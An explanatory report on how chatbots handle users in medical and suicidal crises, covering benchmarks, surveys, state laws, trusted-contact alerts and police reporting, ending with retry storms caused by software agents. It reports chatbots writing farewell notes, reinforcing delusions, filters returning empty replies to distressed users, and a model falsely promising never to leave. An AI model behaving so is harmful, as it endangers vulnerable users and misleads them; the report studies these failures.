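Emergency dispatchers can coach CPR by telephone. They ask whether the patient is awake and whether he is breathing normally, since occasional gasps can look like breathing. If the answer to both is no, they tell the caller to put the phone on speaker, place her hands in the middle of his chest, and push hard and fast. They count aloud to keep her in rhythm. They can also send someone to fetch a defibrillator and tell the caller when the ambulance is close.

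When a dispatcher is coaching a woman through CPR on her father, an assistant can give most of the same instructions, but they are redundant. Two voices counting at different speeds would make her compressions worse, and she can't scroll through text with both hands on his chest. After telling her to follow the dispatcher, the assistant should stay quiet unless she asks for something. It might show the address in large type, or translate if she and the dispatcher share no language.

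The assistant's own coaching matters much more if the emergency call does not connect or nobody answers. The assistant should then speak aloud if it can, give one instruction at a time, and have somebody else keep trying the emergency number.

When the crew arrives, the assistant should stop coaching. The crew can see the patient and his heart rhythm, and they decide how long to continue resuscitation. They may still need the times of the daughter's messages. If she wrote at 21:14 that her father had just collapsed and at 21:16 that she had started compressions, the assistant can show her those times to read out to them. If she asks whether the crew should carry on, it should tell her that it cannot judge this from the conversation and she can ask them.

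## Do chatbots connect suicidal users to human help?

Unlike a woman who wants an ambulance for her collapsed father, a person thinking about suicide may not want anyone to come, and often nobody else knows there is a reason to. A chatbot can usually do no more than keep the person talking and make it easier for them to reach another human being.

Crisis hotlines use a method called "question, persuade, and refer", which the public can also learn. It involves asking someone directly whether they are thinking of suicide, persuading them to seek care, and telling them where to find it. *AI and Suicide Prevention* (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, relays a suggestion that chatbots might do this without being emergency services themselves.

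### What companies do with a suicidal message

First, a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) checks the user's message for signs of suicide or self-harm. The companies that Saltz and Leibowicz discuss all had filters for single messages by early 2026. Risk that builds over many messages, or across separate chats, is harder to detect.

AI companies handle messages about suicide differently. In February 2026, Google's policy for Gemini was to show crisis resources and end the exchange if a message very probably concerned suicide. Anthropic's classifier triggered a crisis banner. OpenAI had ChatGPT reply sympathetically, give a crisis line and suggest grounding exercises, which turn a person's attention to their immediate surroundings. Meta gave developers a classifier and let them decide whether to block replies or show a banner. DeepSeek had published no policy.

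Companies may also check the chatbot's replies. In *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), OpenAI says classifiers automatically block responses that break the model's safety training. It also says ChatGPT refers Americans to 988, British users to Samaritans, and people elsewhere to an online directory of helplines. But OpenAI acknowledges that ChatGPT might give the right helpline number at first and then, many messages later, give an answer that breaks its own rules.

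Partnership on AI's *How AI Companies are Handling Suicide and Self-Harm Today* lists six common types of response, from crisis-line referrals to therapeutic techniques such as grounding. Saltz and Leibowicz knew of no company that connected suicidal users directly with a human supporter. ChatGPT's trusted-contact feature has since gone a little further, but in most cases the user still has to make the call.

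### Nobody can predict who will attempt suicide

Partnership on AI warns that assessments of how much danger a user is in have little power to predict actual suicide or self-harm, although a chatbot would ideally make that judgment and respond accordingly. Saltz and Leibowicz quote Robert Litman, who co-founded the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that of every hundred people at high risk, three or four will die by suicide over the next couple of years.

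Professionals who meet patients in person also struggle to predict suicide attempts. *Using Machine Learning Models to Improve Clinicians' Assessments of Suicide Risk* (Nonacs, 2025) describes a Mass General Hospital study that compared clinicians' assessments with their patients' later outcomes. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Machine learning models boost clinicians' ability to predict suicide risk, study finds*, the assessments predicted suicide attempts within 90 days with an AUC of 0.77 among outpatients but only 0.60 in emergency departments (0.5 is equivalent to guessing). A statistical model that used all 87 items the clinicians had recorded reached 0.87 and 0.76, respectively.

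Most AI systems cannot see the best predictor of a suicide attempt, which is a person's history of attempts and self-harm. If a chatbot gave out a crisis line only when it was confident that a user would attempt suicide, nearly everyone who needs the number would not get it. Since a crisis number takes one line of text, a small chance that it will help is reason enough to include it.

### What DistressBench measured

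*DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, October 2026), published by the company Scale AI, is the most detailed test of whether chatbots connect suicidal users to human help. Licensed clinicians and crisis counsellors wrote the users' side of its 718 conversations, which range from loneliness and grief to suicide planning and the aftermath of an attempt. Of these, 299 have one message, and nearly all the rest have three.

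Each conversation has its own list of about ten criteria for a good reply. An AI model drafted most of the lists, but the clinicians reworded 88.5% of the draft criteria and added 1,731 of their own. They gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 20. A reply's score is the combined weight of the criteria it meets, as a percentage of the total.

The researchers ran 25 models three times each. A panel of three AI systems, sometimes drawn from the models being tested, judged whether the final reply met each criterion, and the majority verdict counted. On a sample of 75 conversations, the panel agreed with clinicians at least as well as the clinicians agreed with one another.

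The median model scored 71.4%. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 did best with 88.4%, and its older Llama 4 Maverick came last with 41.2%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.6%, Claude Fable 5.1 71.6% and Gemini 3.7 Flash 68.9%. Example answers written by clinicians scored 98.7%, but the clinicians had the criteria in front of them, so this shows that the criteria can be met but not how well a human would do unprepared.

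The scores differ greatly by type of criterion:

| What the reply should do | Median model | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Avoid moralizing | 98.2% | 99.2% |
| Avoid harmful content | 94.5% | 97.0% |
| Show compassion | 85.2% | 96.9% |
| Recognize the crisis | 82.5% | 93.3% |
| Give resources the user can act on | 70.3% | 86.6% |
| De-escalate | 46.0% | 74.6% |
| Include a safety disclaimer | 8.3% | 84.6% |

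The low figure for disclaimers matters least. The drafting model put a disclaimer criterion on every list, but clinicians cut its weight to about 5% of the total. The figures for resources and de-escalation are more worrying. Models are very good at avoiding wrong statements but noticeably worse at giving useful help. Their average score also barely improved as the danger increased, from 70.0% when the user was planning to harm themselves to 71.9% when they were acting on it.

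Muse Spark 1.2 leads partly because its replies are long. Its median reply was 747 words, compared with 320 for the typical model, and a longer reply has more chances to meet a criterion. After a rough adjustment for length, it falls to seventh place. The adjustment may be too harsh, since a crisis line and a safety plan take up space, but someone in acute distress may not read a reply that long.

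### What the 35.3% figure means

DistressBench measures a recognition-action gap, which is how often models recognize a crisis but miss at least one of the resource actions that the clinician specified. Models met every criterion for recognizing the crisis in 36,337 replies, and 12,824 of these (35.3%) missed at least one such action. The rate was 15.9% for the best-scoring model and 69.6% for the worst.

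A reply can count towards the 35.3% even if it refers the user to help, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of suicidal users got no referral. For example, if a clinician wanted a teenager to get a crisis number and a plan for telling a parent that evening, a reply with only the number would count.

To find out what the gap contained, Rein and colleagues examined 200 of these conversations at random. In 94.5% of them, the model had encouraged the user to contact a crisis line, emergency services, a professional or someone they trusted. Applying the sample's percentages to the whole gap gives a rough breakdown for every 1,000 crises that a model fully recognized:

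| Outcome | Conversations per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Missed at least one specified resource action | 353 |
| Final reply offered no route to human help | about 64 |
| No route anywhere that was adequate to the danger | about 28 |
| No route to human help at all | about 19 |

This assumes that replies meeting every resource criterion offered a route to human help. Because the sample has only 200 conversations, the last figure could plausibly be between 11 and 34. Even so, roughly 2% of users in recognized crises were not offered anyone to turn to, far below 35%.

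Many of the other 98% got a general suggestion when the clinician wanted a specific service or safety step. In a separate test that Rein and colleagues cite, Kate Bentley and others scored ten general-purpose models on how well they guided users to human care, and none scored above 30 out of 100.

The gap also leaves out crises that a model did not fully recognize. The 25 models produced 53,475 replies across 713 usable conversations and three runs, so about a third failed at least one recognition criterion. Some of those failures are debatable, because clinicians disagreed more about recognition than about anything else, mainly over whether a reply must name the user's distress or can just respond to it sensibly. It is unknown how many of the failed replies still directed the user to help.

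A few users got no reply. Claude Fable 5 returned an empty final message in 7.5% of attempts, apparently because a filter blocked it, compared with 1.7% for Claude Fable 5.1. For Claude Fable 5, the filter acted on 34.2% of conversations in which the user grew increasingly agitated, but on only 0.8% of those about planning suicide. A benchmark that counted refusals as safe would have given these empty messages full marks. The researchers accessed both models through a developer interface, so people using Anthropic's own app may not encounter the same filter.

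### Obvious crises and indirect ones

Transluce, a San Francisco nonprofit that studies AI behaviour, tested a wider range of models in August 2026. It simulated more than 50,000 conversations between 157 invented users and 77 versions of models released since May 2024. Some users were suicidal, and others had psychosis or mania. Automated judges scored 14 behaviours that Transluce had defined with more than 30 clinical experts. OpenAI and Anthropic supplied anonymized patterns from real chats to make the simulated users more realistic.

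The newer models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide, and they connected users to human support much more often than older models did. They also reinforced delusions or mania less often. The newest models did so in 2% to 36% of conversations, compared with 69% to 82% for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5.

The remaining problems mostly arise when a user asks for help with a task. Recent models still help write a story about suicide when details suggest the story is about the user, and in a few cases they helped write farewell notes to loved ones. "Models aren't great at detecting that, and they'll still help with the task," Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, said in Axios' *Study*.

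Axios also reports that chatbots increasingly combine helpful and harmful behaviour in a single reply, for example by urging the user to seek support and then writing the farewell note anyway. This is some improvement, since older systems often wrote the note without the advice, but a test that only checked for a crisis number would pass the reply. Transluce found that, apart from showing resource banners, the consumer apps were not generally safer than the same models used outside the apps.

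The company mpathic tested six models on 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each, designed by 50 licensed clinicians, according to Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues*. Clinicians also graded the replies. mpathic's *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that the models generally avoided harm and often noticed distress, but were less consistent in responding as a clinician would expect in a real crisis. According to GeekWire, Gemini 2.5 Flash did well on obvious signs and less well on subtle early ones, while GPT-5.2 was the best at avoiding harm but was not always proactive enough.

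Companies have since replaced these models, and mpathic earns money advising the leading labs on how to improve theirs. Its main finding, that chatbots are most likely to miss suicidal users who never mention wanting to die, is still credible because Transluce found a similar weakness with different methods. Both evaluations rely on people or software simulating users in crisis.

### When a crisis number feels like a dismissal

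Some users have the opposite complaint. Someone grieving for a brother who killed himself years ago, or asking how to support a suicidal friend, may get a hotline number and little else.

Studies of older models give some support to this complaint. *Between Help and Harm* (Arnaiz-Rodriguez, 2026) tested five of them on 2,046 messages and found that all relied on formulaic responses and often misread the user's situation. *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk* (Judd, Vaz and colleagues, 2026) found that one model, OLMo-2-32b, became less likely to invite further conversation as a user showed more signs of risk. This is contrary to good clinical practice, and the paper warns that users may feel dismissed or abandoned. Caution can even interfere with a referral. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Answered High-Risk Questions About Suicide, New Study Finds*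 reports that, in a 2025 study, ChatGPT tended to avoid direct answers even when asked where to find good online resources for suicidal thoughts.

DistressBench cannot measure how common needless referrals are, because all of its users are in distress. A chatbot that gave everyone a crisis number, even people asking for a recipe, would lose no points. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026) makes the related criticism that most evaluations have concentrated on emergencies and neglected ordinary conversations about mental health.

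Another part of DistressBench suggests that models often leave out a resource by preference rather than inability. For criteria that a model had failed, the researchers showed it two unlabeled replies, its own and a clinician's that met the criterion, and asked which was better to send. In a separate step, they showed the model the criterion and asked which reply met it. For 85% of the weight lost on failed criteria, the model could identify the reply that met the criterion but did not prefer it. When the missing item was a resource, the model's written explanation defended leaving it out 39.4% of the time.

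Part of this was style, since models more often chose a reply that met the criterion when another model had written it. But the models may sometimes have been right to leave out a route to help. In 21% of the multi-message conversations that the researchers examined within the gap, the model had offered one earlier and did not repeat it in the final reply. DistressBench counts that as a failure, though a user who read it minutes earlier may not need it again.

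Whether a chatbot keeps talking to a suicidal user probably matters more than whether it gives a crisis line number. Sentio's *Are Large Language Models Clinically Safe in Mental Health Crises?* found that only two of the six 2025 models it tested regularly invited the user to continue the conversation. According to the study, continuing may help someone feel supported until they can reach a human, while stopping and insisting on outside help may be more responsible for a system that cannot keep anyone safe.

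The case for ending the conversation assumes that the user will then call someone. If they don't, they have lost the one conversation they were having. Saltz and Leibowicz consider the possibility that cutting someone off in a crisis is itself harmful. The objection to giving crisis numbers is therefore strong when the number replaces the conversation, but much weaker when it takes up one sentence of an attentive reply.

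### Do people use the referral, and does it help?

DistressBench, Transluce and mpathic don't measure what happens after the chatbot's reply, so they can't show whether a real person would have called for help.

Many suicidal users would probably not seek human help even if a chatbot suggested it. Saltz and Leibowicz note that, by some counts, more than half of people with mental health conditions never seek treatment. Some avoid helplines because they fear being put in a psychiatric hospital against their will. Trans Lifeline's *The Problem With 988* (2024) argues that this fear has a basis, since calling a hotline can lead to harmful interventions by police and hospitals. Men die by suicide at much higher rates than women, yet Crisis Text Line's *Exploring Mental Health Trends Among Boys and Men* (2026) reports that fewer than 20% of the people who text the service are boys or men.

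Other users already have someone they could tell. *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports on Sophie Rottenberg, who died at 29. She had a therapist, parents and a best friend, but told none of them about the suicidal thoughts she described to the chatbot. Advising someone in her position to find a therapist would add nothing, but it might help to work with her on a message telling her therapist about those thoughts.

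Getting more users to act on referrals to human help could easily matter more than closing the gaps in referral that benchmarks measure. Suppose chatbots refer 980 of 1,000 users in recognized crises, and 10% of those users follow through, so that 98 reach someone. Referring all 1,000 would raise that to 100 at the same rate, while persuading 15% of the original 980 to follow through would raise it to 147.

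The evidence that crisis lines help is encouraging but limited. In 2003 and 2004, Madelyn Gould's team assessed 1,085 suicidal callers to eight American crisis centres and found that they were less suicidal at the end of the call than at the start. The 380 callers the team reached again within three weeks reported less hopelessness and psychological pain. But the study had no comparison group, and people often call at their worst moment, so some would have felt better anyway.

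A personal introduction seems to work better than a phone number. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research on adolescents with depression and anxiety in which a "warm handoff", where one provider directly connects the patient to the next, was significantly more effective than an electronic referral. A few products for schools already do something similar. When researchers for Common Sense Media's *AI Mental Health Apps* simulated crises in two of them, Sonar and Alongside, a person phoned the test account's guardian and notified the school. This works because the school already knows who the student is and whom to call, information ChatGPT usually doesn't have.

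### What the law requires

California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over repeated conversations, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. The law may well cover general-purpose assistants, since it defines companion chatbots by what they can do.

To offer such a chatbot, an operator must have a protocol for preventing it from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, such as a hotline or text line, and the operator must publish the details on its website. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot is not human and that they should take a break. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per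 violation.

A similar law took effect in New York in November 2025. It requires companion chatbots to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to a crisis service. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Both laws require a referral, but neither requires anyone to take over. From July 2027, California operators must also report each year how many crisis referrals their chatbots have issued. They don't have to report how many users followed one, so an operator could reach a high total by showing the hotline number to people who don't need it. Counting how often users tap the number to call would be a better start.

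## What should a chatbot do when the user refuses help, or nobody can take over?

California and New York require companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis service, but neither law covers what should happen if the user declines. Refusals are likely. Only a minority of people who see a crisis line's number while searching online about suicide call it, and Nepal and colleagues cite research in which people with more severe symptoms tended to be the least willing to seek help.

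### Up to ten refusals

In September 2026, Nepal and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies. Each began with a simulated user expressing a wish to be dead, thoughts of suicide, or an intention to act. Whenever the chatbot recommended outside help, the user declined, up to ten times. After the tenth refusal, or as soon as a reply contained no recommendation, the user changed the subject to medieval history.

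Every conversation included a referral, and in 99.7% of conversations it came in the first reply. The chatbots differed widely in how long they kept recommending outside help after the user refused it. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 continued through 0.01 refusals and Gemini 3.7 Flash through 9.94. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations.

| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Replies to refusals that asked about safety | Replies to refusals that offered to keep talking | Referred again after the subject changed |
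|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3% | 2.0% | 0.7% | 99.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 66.0% | 97.0% | 94.6% | 89.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 20.7% | 99.2% | 94.6% | 54.7% |
| ChatGPT default model | 0% | 98.4% | 100% | 34.0% |
| GLM 5.3 | 0% | 79.9% | 96.7% | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 76.0% |

Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated its referral and did little else. GPT-5.6 Luna also kept referring, but it asked about safety and offered to go on talking, so a chatbot can do both. Claude Opus 5.5 almost always dropped the referral immediately, but made another in three-quarters of its conversations after the subject changed. The persistence score doesn't reflect these later referrals because the script moved on at the first reply without one, so a chatbot that paused for one turn got the same score as one that stopped referring altogether.

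Chatbots persisted through somewhat more refusals when users said they intended to act than when users only wished to be dead (4.3 versus 3.0), but persistence varied far more from one chatbot to another.

In all five cases where the researchers could compare two versions of a chatbot, the newer one persisted less. Persistence fell by about half in both OpenAI lines and was already close to zero in the two Claude lines. The data don't show why it fell, but developers may have been responding to the complaint that a crisis number feels like a dismissal.

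Chatbots urged the user to seek outside help in 8,818 replies to refusals, but asked what was stopping the user in only 173 (2.0%) of them. Most of the 8,818 replies came from persistent chatbots, which had up to ten chances per conversation to ask. GLM 5.3, which gave up early, asked in 12.2% of its replies to refusals.

The simulated user had no age, history or circumstances and always declined in the same words, whereas a real person might soften or explain. The researchers used a developer interface, without the extra instructions and safety layers that consumer apps may add. A language model classified the chatbots' replies, and one person checked a sample of 100. The figures for safety questions are therefore less certain than those for referrals, on which two separate models agreed 98.6% of the time.

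### Why people would rather tell a chatbot

A chatbot that did ask would hear a wide range of reasons. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026), in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden*, surveyed 202 American adults with recent mental health problems who had used a chatbot for emotional support. About half had thought about suicide or wished to be dead in the past year. They gave these reasons, among others, for turning to a chatbot instead of a person:

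| Reason | Share of participants |
|---|---|
| Did not want to burden or worry anyone | 62.4% |
| Feared judgment or misunderstanding | 53.0% |
| Had nobody they trusted to talk to | 40.1% |
| Could not afford professional help | 30.7% |
| Could not get professional help soon enough | 29.2% |
| Did not think the problem was serious enough | 27.7% |
| Feared what might happen if they told a professional | 21.3% |

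Lack of access to care explains only part of this, since 71.3% of participants were in therapy, taking psychiatric medication, or both. One participant feared that if a hospital admitted them, nobody would look after their husband, who has Alzheimer's disease. Giving this person a crisis number a second time doesn't solve the problem of who would care for their husband.

Nearly nine in ten participants had received a suggestion to seek professional or crisis support, and almost all of them approved of it. But participants who received this suggestion more often were not detectably more likely to contact a professional afterwards. Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with about twice the odds that participants contacted someone they trusted. The suggestions may not have caused this, because people with close friends may mention them more, which would prompt the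 suggestion.

Varadarajan and colleagues also asked participants to rank six replies to a user who says they are thinking about killing themselves and partly want to do it. The favourite reply acknowledged what the user had said and then showed standard crisis resources. Participants disagreed about whether to connect the user to a human immediately, with 21.8% ranking that reply first and 24.8% ranking it last.

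The researchers then compared each person's average rank for the three replies that offered resources or a human with their average rank for the three that continued the conversation. The resulting score runs from −3, a complete preference for continuing the conversation, to +3, a complete preference for resources or a human. Participants with no suicidal thoughts in the past year averaged +1.30, those with any such thoughts +0.54, and those with at least two signs of high risk +0.07. The highest-risk group was therefore roughly neutral on average rather than opposed to outside help.

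Preferences about a hypothetical crisis can't show which reply would keep someone safe, and a survey can't include people who died in one. But the survey suggests that developers will find more support for escalation if they ask the general public what a chatbot should do than if they ask suicidal users.

### How hard to press

Repeating a referral takes only one line, and a user who refuses at first may feel differently an hour later. But repeating it may also drive some users away. Suppose that among 1,000 users who have refused once, repeating the referral persuades 30 to call but makes 50 close the chat. Repeating it is then worthwhile only if the benefit of a call is more than about 1.7 times the harm of a lost conversation. No study has measured how often either outcome occurs, or how much good a call does or harm a lost conversation causes.

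The survey gives some reason to avoid repeating the same words. In it, 81.2% of participants had received generic or repetitive replies, and most of these participants said a chatbot should not respond that way. People who got such replies more often also reported more bad outcomes, such as feeling worse afterwards.

A chatbot that drops the referral and keeps talking respects the user's answer and stays in contact, but it may become a substitute for the people it was meant to lead the user to. In the scripted conversations, the chatbots that stopped referring soonest were also the most likely to present themselves as the user's support. ChatGPT suggested 988 to Sophie Rottenberg, the young woman who confided only in the chatbot, but Chatterjee reports that it is unclear whether she contacted the line. Her mother believes that the conversations, which ran to nearly 1,800 pages, kept her from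 opening up to anyone else.

Suicide-prevention training for laypeople recommends finding out what keeps a person from accepting help and helping with that obstacle. If a user says she doesn't want to worry her sister, the chatbot can offer to help write a two-line message asking whether her sister is free tonight. If she fears a hospital will lock her up, it can explain what normally happens on a crisis call, including when the line might involve emergency services. The chatbot should not assume that a relative is safe to tell or promise how anyone will react.

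This approach has the most plausible reasoning, but no direct evidence from chatbots supports it. Nepal and colleagues note that programmes encouraging people to seek help have improved their attitudes but, on average, have not changed their behaviour. A chatbot may also be worse at this than a person.

Asking about the obstacle is still a sensible default before a chatbot concludes that it cannot help, because the question is quick and the answer shows whether a different referral might work. If the user won't discuss it, the chatbot can leave the referral for a while, keep asking whether they are safe, and raise the referral again when something changes, especially if the danger grows. No trial has tested how many refusals justify leaving it, or for how long, by measuring whether people reach help.

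A chatbot should not promise never to leave, whether or not it refers the user elsewhere. Claude Opus 5 made that promise to the user who declined a crisis line, but a usage limit or a flat battery can break it within the hour. Varadarajan and colleagues advise developers to avoid promises of permanent presence or guaranteed confidentiality. Their participants rated honesty about uncertainty and limitations as more important than warmth.

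### When nobody answers

Sometimes the user agrees to call a helpline and nobody picks up. Help may still be available, so the chatbot should suggest another route, such as texting the service, ringing a different helpline or, if the user might act soon, calling the emergency number.

In the meantime, the chatbot can help the user get through the next hour. It can suggest that they put distance between themselves and anything they might use to harm themselves. GPT-5.6 Luna gave this advice in 97.3% of its replies to users who refused help, Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.9% and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 3.8%. The chatbot can also help the user sort out what they are thinking. Among 98 survey participants who answered a question about putting off acting on suicidal or self-harm urges, help with sorting out their thoughts was the chatbot behaviour most strongly associated with having put it off. A delay can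 matter a great deal if the urge passes or a counsellor becomes free in that time.

The chatbot should also tell the user plainly if it can't phone anyone for them, and whether it has alerted anybody.

### Is it ever right to end the conversation?

In February 2026, Google's policy required Gemini to end the exchange with a suicidal user, which can remove the only support that person has. In the survey, 16.3% of participants said AI was the only support they used, and 70% of that group had had suicidal thoughts in the past year.

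The chatbot should sometimes stop, such as when the user wants to go, a counsellor is on the line, or the conversation is doing harm, so that q1 is lower than q0. More than half of the survey's participants said a chatbot had, at least occasionally, normalized a harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to other people, or reinforced an unfounded belief. Two-thirds of participants with active suicidal thoughts said so.

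Even then, ending the conversation is a crude remedy, because the company could instead start a new one with a more careful model or bring in a person. A request for a suicide method is also no reason to end the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) states that ChatGPT is trained to refuse that request, steer towards safer responses and show local crisis resources, all of which it can do while the conversation continues.

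If the company ends the conversation, it should at least have somebody ready to take over, since the user may have just refused to call anyone.

### Alerting someone the user has chosen

ChatGPT's trusted-contact feature, which began rolling out in May 2026, asks for the user's consent before a crisis instead of during one. An adult user can name one other adult in the app's settings, and that person has a week to accept the invitation. heise's *ChatGPT introduces optional trusted contact for mental health crises* reports that the feature is available in most countries, but only on personal accounts.

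When automated monitoring detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to reach out to that person themselves. A small team of trained people then reviews the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a brief email, text or app notification with the general reason and a request to check in, but no details of the chat.

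An hour is too long for someone who is about to act, so ChatGPT still has to direct that person to emergency services. OpenAI also doesn't describe any step where the contact confirms that they reached the user. The alert is stronger than a referral because it doesn't depend on the user making a call, but it fails as a hand-off if nobody reads it.

Enrolment is probably the weakest step. NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had never mentioned the feature to the reporter, her editor or several other users, or to a colleague who set up a new account. When the reporter asked the voice version about it directly, it suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI said the feature did not yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to someone who types about suicidal thoughts. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

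Suppose 5% of users in danger have named a contact, monitoring catches 80% of their crises, reviewers alert the contact in 80% of those cases, and 70% of alerted contacts reach the user in time. A contact would then reach about 2.2% of all users in danger in time. Perfect detection would raise that to 2.8%, while doubling enrolment would raise it to 4.5%. Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention centre at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that the ideal would be to offer the feature to everyone before any emergency.

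Ursula Whiteside, a psychologist whose nonprofit runs peer support groups, found in focus groups that people who had struggled with suicidal thoughts liked the idea of choosing a contact while they were thinking clearly. But Jennifer Lockman, who runs a suicide prevention clinic in Alabama, expects people who have never told anyone about their thoughts to be more reluctant. Many of them believe they are a burden, and that belief was also the most common reason people in the survey gave for confiding in a chatbot.

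### Reporting users to the police

Companies can also alert people whom the user has not chosen. In September 2026, a Florida woman allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" a sheriff's office. According to Constantin's *‘You are never truly anonymous’* (2026), Anthropic reported the chat and deputies arrested her at home. Nobody knows whether she would have attacked anyone. The account rests on an arrest report, and Tech Times UK's *Think Your AI Conversations Are Private?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not confirmed the case.

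OpenAI made the opposite choice in June 2025, when it suspended an account over conversations about gun violence but did not tell the police. In February 2026 the account's owner killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI said it had found no credible and imminent plan. The province has sued the company for failing to notify the authorities (Moon, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting*).

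*When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for such disclosures. The criteria start from American rules on when doctors, therapists and communications providers may break confidentiality to prevent harm. "Presumptive" criteria allow narrow exceptions that the AI company has published in advance.

| Criterion | What it asks | Strength |
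|---|---|---|
| Severity | Does the conversation involve serious harm to life or physical safety? | Required |
| Imminence | Is the harm about to happen? | Presumptive |
| Identifiable target | Is it clear which person, place or group is at risk? | Presumptive |
| Judgment | Does a person decide, based on facts in the conversation and on factors the company has published? | Required |
| Recipient | Does the report go to someone suited to the risk? | Recommended |
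| Minimal information | Does the company pass on only what is necessary? | Required |
| Later use | Does the state separately control use of the conversation to punish the user? | Recommended, for the state |
| Notice | Do users know the rules in advance, and does the company tell them about a report once the danger is over? | Required in advance, recommended afterwards |

A user who describes using a knife on a particular person tonight would meet the criteria, but one who vents anger by writing "I want to kill them", with no sign of a target or a plan, would not. The main exception is a user who has made concrete preparations, such as buying a gun for an attack, but hasn't named a date or place. A person must first confirm that the user intends to attack and could realistically do so.

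Outsiders can't tell whether that exception would have covered Tumbler Ridge, because that depends on what the killer wrote. British Columbia's attorney general says OpenAI has refused to share the chats with the province (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). OpenAI has since loosened its rule and may now report a user who has not explicitly discussed the target, means or timing. This change should lead to reports on more attackers, but also on more people who would never have hurt anyone. Two well-known cases aren't enough to determine when companies should report a user, and companies publish little about how many reports they make or how often those reports are wrong.

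### Why suicidal users are a different case

Cheon and colleagues recommend sending the police only reports of danger to others, and referring cases of self-harm to crisis support or to emergency services that can reduce the risk. Suicide is not a crime in most places, and fear of being forced into treatment can lead people to hide suicidal thoughts from clinicians or avoid seeking help. They recommend this rather than require it, partly because American medical privacy rules allow reports to the police about self-harm.

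Police can check on someone who won't call anybody, and a hospital can keep them safe overnight against their will. But officers and an anxious person can misread each other, and a hospital may hold someone who was never going to attempt suicide. A 2019 legal article that Cheon and colleagues cite warned that automated suicide detection on social media could lead to both confrontations with police and unnecessary admissions. Such warnings and the fears in the survey show how police visits and forced admission could do harm, but not how often they do or how many lives the visits save.

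Suicide is also hard to predict. If 35 of every 1,000 people at high risk die by suicide over two years, in line with Robert Litman's estimate, that is about one death every three weeks. If the police visited all 1,000 in a single week, at most about one visit in 3,000 would prevent a death that week. The odds are very different for a user who says they have already taken an overdose. That person needs an ambulance whether or not they agree to one, and a company that can locate them has a strong reason to send it.

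A user may threaten both kinds of harm, for instance by writing that they will kill their family and then themselves. Under the criteria, the company would give the police only the information relevant to the danger to the family, and would direct the user to crisis support.

Users can't easily find out which rule applies to them. Cheon and colleagues read 27 public documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Only OpenAI's documents limited reports to the police to cases of danger to others. The other five companies' documents do not rule out telling the police about a suicidal user. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it was "currently" not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, but its privacy policy still allows broader sharing with governments.

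## Do software agents stop when the job cannot be done?

Repeated attempts to help a failing computer system can make the failure worse. When a program gets an error from another program, it usually sends the request again. This often works, because many faults last only a moment. But if the other program is failing because it is overloaded, every new request adds to its load.

### How one request becomes 64

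*Addressing Cascading Failures*, a chapter of Google's book on running large services, gives the example of an overloaded database. When a user clicks a button on a web page, code in the page sends a request to a frontend server, which calls a backend server, which queries the database. The page code, the frontend and the backend each retry three times after an error, so each makes four attempts.

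The backend tries the database four times and reports a failure. The frontend then asks the backend again, which sets off four more attempts, and the web page repeats the whole process. By the time the page gives up, one click has sent the database:

4 × 4 × 4 = 64 requests

Each layer follows a sensible rule but has no information about what the others are doing. If an AI agent operates the page and also makes four attempts, the total rises to 256.

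Retries can also keep an overload going. Suppose a server can handle 10,000 requests a second and receives 10,100. It rejects 100, and clients retry those a second later, along with the next 10,100. The server then rejects 200, then 300, and fewer and fewer requests succeed the first time. If the server crashes, the remaining servers have to take on its work. Google warns that the service may not recover even if demand drops to 9,000 requests a second, because rejecting requests also uses computing resources.

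A post on tianpan.co (2026) describes an agent that answers a single request by making dozens of tool calls at once, all subject to the same usage limit. The first few calls reach the limit, the agent retries, and the retries also count against the limit, so failed attempts use up the user's whole allowance. The post recommends retrying any operation no more than two or three times, counted across all layers.

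### Built-in rules for standing down

Engineers write rules into software that make it wait, or give up, without having to understand the fault.

The mildest limit on retrying is backoff, which lengthens the wait after each failure, for example from one second to two, four and eight. Google recommends adding a random amount to each wait so that thousands of programs that failed at the same moment don't all retry at once. Identical copies of an assistant could cause a similar surge if they all decided to call an ambulance.

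A retry limit caps the number of attempts. Google suggests limiting retries for each request and also considering a limit for the whole server process, such as 60 retries a minute. Once the process reaches that limit, it returns an error for any further failure instead of retrying.

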